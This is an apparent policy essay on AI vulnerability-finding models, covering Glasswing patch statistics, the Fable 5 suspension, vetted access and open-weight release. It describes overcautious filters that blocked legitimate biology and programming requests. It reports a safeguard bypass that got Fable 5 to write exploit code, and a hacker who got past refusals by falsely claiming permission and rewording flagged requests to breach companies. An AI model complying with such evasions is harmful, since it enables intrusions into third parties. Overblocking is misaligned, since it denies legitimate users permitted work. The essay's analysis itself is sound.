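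The calculation also leaves out new flaws that programmers introduce in the meantime. It counts a flaw as closed once a patch exists, even though a hospital is no safer until it installs the patch.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing gives some idea of the real repair rate. Anthropic reported that by late May, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't measure how much of the partners' other software is now safer. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's public records.

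Those records cover Anthropic's separate search of open-source software. The May figures are preserved on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the later ones come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

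Maintainers patched 532 flaws between those dates, or about 99 a month, while an average of about 3,000 reported flaws remained unpatched. At that rate, about 3% a month, they would fix about 14% of the flaws in a five-month head start.

The true repair rate may be higher. Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws without an independent check, so some may not be real. Anthropic can also miss repairs that maintainers don't announce, and if many of the reports arrived late in the period, maintainers had less time to respond. However, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and most had not reached any maintainer.

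Defenders of open-source software are mainly short of people, so access to a better model was probably not their main bottleneck. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Companies working on their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

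### Disputed results

The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reporting that maintainers had fixed only 217 of the 37,966 findings. The 217 comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of individual findings, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes. Since September, the ledger had gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard's count had risen by 208. The 37,966 includes thousands of candidates that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, which maintainers couldn't be expected to fix.

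VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, but anyone can check its main figures against Anthropic's.

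Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Publishing the ledger and dashboard partly addresses the complaint about trust, though the ledger and dashboard should agree with each other.

By VulnCheck's count, attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 numbered flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. Attackers exploit few flaws in any case. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws numbered this year are on CISA's list of exploited flaws. A head start would help defenders far more if they knew in advance which flaws to fix first.

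Large software companies are shipping security fixes faster. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month last year. According to Hackaday, Microsoft credits AI-driven bug hunting for the increase, though nobody has separated Mythos Preview's contribution from that of other models. Customers still have to test and install the fixes.

Others are trying to shorten the delay. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an offer by Canonical, the maker of the Ubuntu operating system, to let paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now release fixes more often because a second researcher had repeatedly found the same bugs as an AI tool. Such repeat discoveries also mean that Anthropic's unreported findings become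 less valuable with time, because if other people can find the same flaws, attackers can too.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government tried a much stricter control in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

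On 26 June the department allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. One condition was that Anthropic proactively detect and address security risks, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the weights came with an MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them with very few conditions. For about two weeks, anyone could download a new Chinese model while ordinary customers could not use Anthropic's best models. GLM-5.2 was less capable than Fable 5, but it was good enough for much ordinary security work.

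The directive followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what amounts to a substitution test. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

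If this is right, suspending Fable 5 removed no ability shown in the report. Anthropic ran the test itself and wanted its product back on sale, but others can repeat it with models that are still available. The government may also have feared that the same method would lead to more dangerous abilities, though Anthropic said nobody had found a method that did so broadly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two accounts.

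Anthropic did not object to government control in principle, but it wanted the power to block unsafe releases to come from a law with a transparent process. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export.

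In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argued that the ban mostly hurt defenders. He wrote that attackers could already break into most networks, and that if a shortage of undiscovered flaws had been holding them back, AI tools should by then have produced a visible surge in break-ins. He wanted frontier models to reach as many defenders as possible, including junior engineers, students and hobbyists.

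His argument is reasonable for ordinary intrusions, many of which begin with a stolen password. It applies less to well-defended targets, where attackers need new exploits, and he wrote it before an open-weight model could build them reliably. His argument also weakens part of the case for giving the models to defenders. If undiscovered flaws aren't what limits attackers, finding and repairing more of them won't stop most break-ins. This objection applies less to Saxe's hope that AI agents will also fix faulty settings and other exposures.

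### Choosing who gets access

Vetted access is meant to restrict attackers without cutting off defenders. Anthropic began with the Glasswing partners and a programme that removes some safeguards for verified security professionals, then opened its three tiers in October. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits to repair open-source software, and it gave researchers at Calif the access they used to find one of October's PHP flaws.

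Uren describes a case that shows why developers might want to check users as well as requests. A hacker of doubtful skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, telling the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded those requests and carried on. Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent, and that governments should focus on securing systems.

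Vetting would supply some of the missing context, because a developer could ask for evidence that the user works in security and has the target's permission. It would not stop someone with a stolen key. It would also favour people whose employers can vouch for them, and could exclude many of the students and volunteers Saxe wants to include.

Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a smaller version of the same idea. At the illustrative repair rate of 15% a month, about 7% of flaws would be fixed in two weeks. That may be enough time for a few partners to test their most important products, but not for most users to install the resulting fixes.

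### Defenders whom closed models refuse

People without vetted access have to work with a model's safeguards, which often block legitimate requests. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help it. With Fable 5, Anthropic blocked many requests it expected to be harmless, so that small bypasses would be less likely to reach anything dangerous. The filter it added before the model's return blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted routine programming more often.

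Biologists also had harmless requests blocked when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions. The company then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow more harmless uses. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

These drawbacks count against a restriction even when it works. They matter most when a good open-weight substitute exists, because an attacker can then switch models and avoid the filter. A defender can switch too, but their company may forbid Chinese models or lack the hardware to run one privately.

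### Who controls the switch

Restrictions on closed models also give a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, power over everyone who depends on those models. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Chinese models handle roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, according to National Law Review. That share reflects price as well as politics, and OpenRouter is only part of the market. Still, when customers switch from a closed American model to one they run on their own computers, they are no longer covered by the monitoring that might have caught misuse.

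An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, took account of open-weight substitutes. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. A closed model would therefore have become exempt once a more powerful open-weight model was published. But the rule measured power by the number of training operations, so an open-weight model that matched a closed one with less computation would not have triggered the exemption.

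The Commerce Department never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, while tightening its control of chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The aim is to limit China's use of US chips to train its best models, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

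If the rule works, future Chinese models may take longer to catch up. It can't affect copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

### A release that nobody can undo

The main argument for caution about open-weight models is that a developer can reverse a restriction but not a release. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but Z.ai can't take back GLM-5.3.

Delaying an open release can be worthwhile even when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose the release would bring benefits worth one unit a month, with a 5% chance of causing lasting harm worth 100 units, and two months of testing would reveal the danger in time to cancel it. Waiting forgoes two units of benefit but prevents five units of expected harm, so it is the better choice.

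The result changes if another company has already released an equally dangerous model. Most of the harm would then happen anyway, so waiting would give up two units for almost no gain. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a criminal may exploit a flaw that a defender with the model would have found.

The case for caution is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability, and there is almost none for the fifth. Developers may not know whether their model will be the first, because a rival could release one at any time.
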